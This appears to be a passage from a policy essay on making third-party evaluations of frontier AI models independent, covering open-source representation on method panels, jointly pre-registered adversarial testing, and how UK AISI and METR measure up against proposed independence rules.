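Open-source advocates have particular reasons to distrust assessors, and general rules on independence may not satisfy them. One remedy would be to give them seats on the panel that chooses the baseline, the comparison models and how hard testers should try to remove safeguards. This is only a proposal, though there have been informal steps towards it. Kapoor and Bommasani helped write AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues thank Nathan Lambert for feedback on their ideas, but they don't claim Lambert's endorsement, and giving feedback is a much weaker role than having a vote.

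Panel seats should go to people who meet the same rules on shares as everyone else, which would favour academics and nonprofit developers over Nvidia's lobbyists. A divided panel might deadlock, so it could settle methods by majority vote and let the losing side publish its objections before anyone sees the results.

Teams from both sides could also test a model together after registering their predictions. Suppose a worried team predicts that a model will complete a simulated attack in 60% of runs, and a sceptical team predicts 10%. If the model succeeds k times in ten independent runs, the result is

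(0.6 / 0.1)^k × (0.4 / 0.9)^(10 − k)

times as likely under the worried team's prediction as under the sceptical team's. Six successes would favour the worried team by about 1,800 to 1, and one success would favour the sceptics by about 250 to 1. Three successes would hardly distinguish them, because the true rate would probably lie between the two predictions. Even ten runs can therefore settle a large disagreement about ability, if both teams commit themselves beforehand.

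Parts of this have happened separately. UK AISI and EleutherAI worked together on safeguards for open models, but not as opponents testing rival predictions. Government institutes have published three joint testing exercises, and Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Each team should run the model on its own machines, because if an official assessor ran every test and open-source researchers only suggested tasks, the researchers would have to take the results on trust.

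Shared tests for open and closed models are further along. *ANSI's NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program (2026)* describes a programme in which developers submit models to be tested with the same unseen data and measures. The programme began with three tasks, and NIST will publish the results. A release decision would need similar tests for hacking and biology, with safeguards removed from every model. The assessor could then report separately how well each developer's safeguards work.

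Small developers also need a cheap way to get tested. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, announced one in *Scale AI's First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*. Developers of any size could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the US institute. That choice would let them hide bad results. In 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, so a strict rule on share ownership would now keep Scale from assessing Meta or its competitors. Funding tests through a common levy would be better, because small developers wouldn't have to depend on a company with its own interests.

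### How UK AISI and METR measure up

UK AISI and METR already follow some of these rules. "Unknown" means that public evidence doesn't show whether an assessor follows the rule, so the assessor may have a suitable internal rule.

| Rule | UK AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Developers don't choose their assessor | Partly: unreleased models require their consent | Partly: unreleased models require their consent |
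| Lead assessors own no shares in competing developers | Unknown | Unknown, though it has a conflict policy |
| Cooling-off periods | Unknown beyond general civil service rules | Unknown |
| No money from developers | Met: government funding | Partly: no payments, but free model use |
| Assessor controls its reports | Unknown | Partly: Anthropic and OpenAI can require redactions |
| Outsiders can repeat its tests | Partly: its Inspect software is public | Partly: much of its evidence from inside Anthropic is secret |
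| Separate appeal panel | Unknown | Unknown |
| Open-source advocates vote on methods | Unknown | Unknown |
| Somebody else makes the release decision | Met | Met |

METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it couldn't remove. It also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that supplied model access and tokens, so its dependence on developers is at least public. Both organisations could improve their scores at little expense by publishing exact rules on shares and later employment. An independent appeal panel would require money and other institutions' cooperation. Neither organisation could guarantee access to unreleased models without a change in the law.

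### Disagreements and countries the rules can't reach

No rule can settle how much risk is acceptable. A legislature or other public body can openly choose a threshold, but the losing side may still think it is wrong.

Joint work may not bring people's estimates of the risk closer together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about two months. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20%, while the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Joint tests should do better on narrow questions, such as whether a model can break into a particular network, because people get the answer within days.

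The rules also apply only in the countries that adopt them. The *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's NAAIMES Best Practice Document (2026)* gives guidance to third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China, where developers make the strongest open models. Brundage and colleagues note that Chinese data laws and American export controls could both prevent foreign auditors from getting the access they need.

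In January 2026 they knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release. UK AISI and CAISI's work on Kimi K3 six months later shows that such tests are possible, but the testers had no power over Moonshot's decision. If a Chinese developer ignores a finding that its model is dangerous, Western governments can stop their own companies from hosting it, but people elsewhere can still run it.
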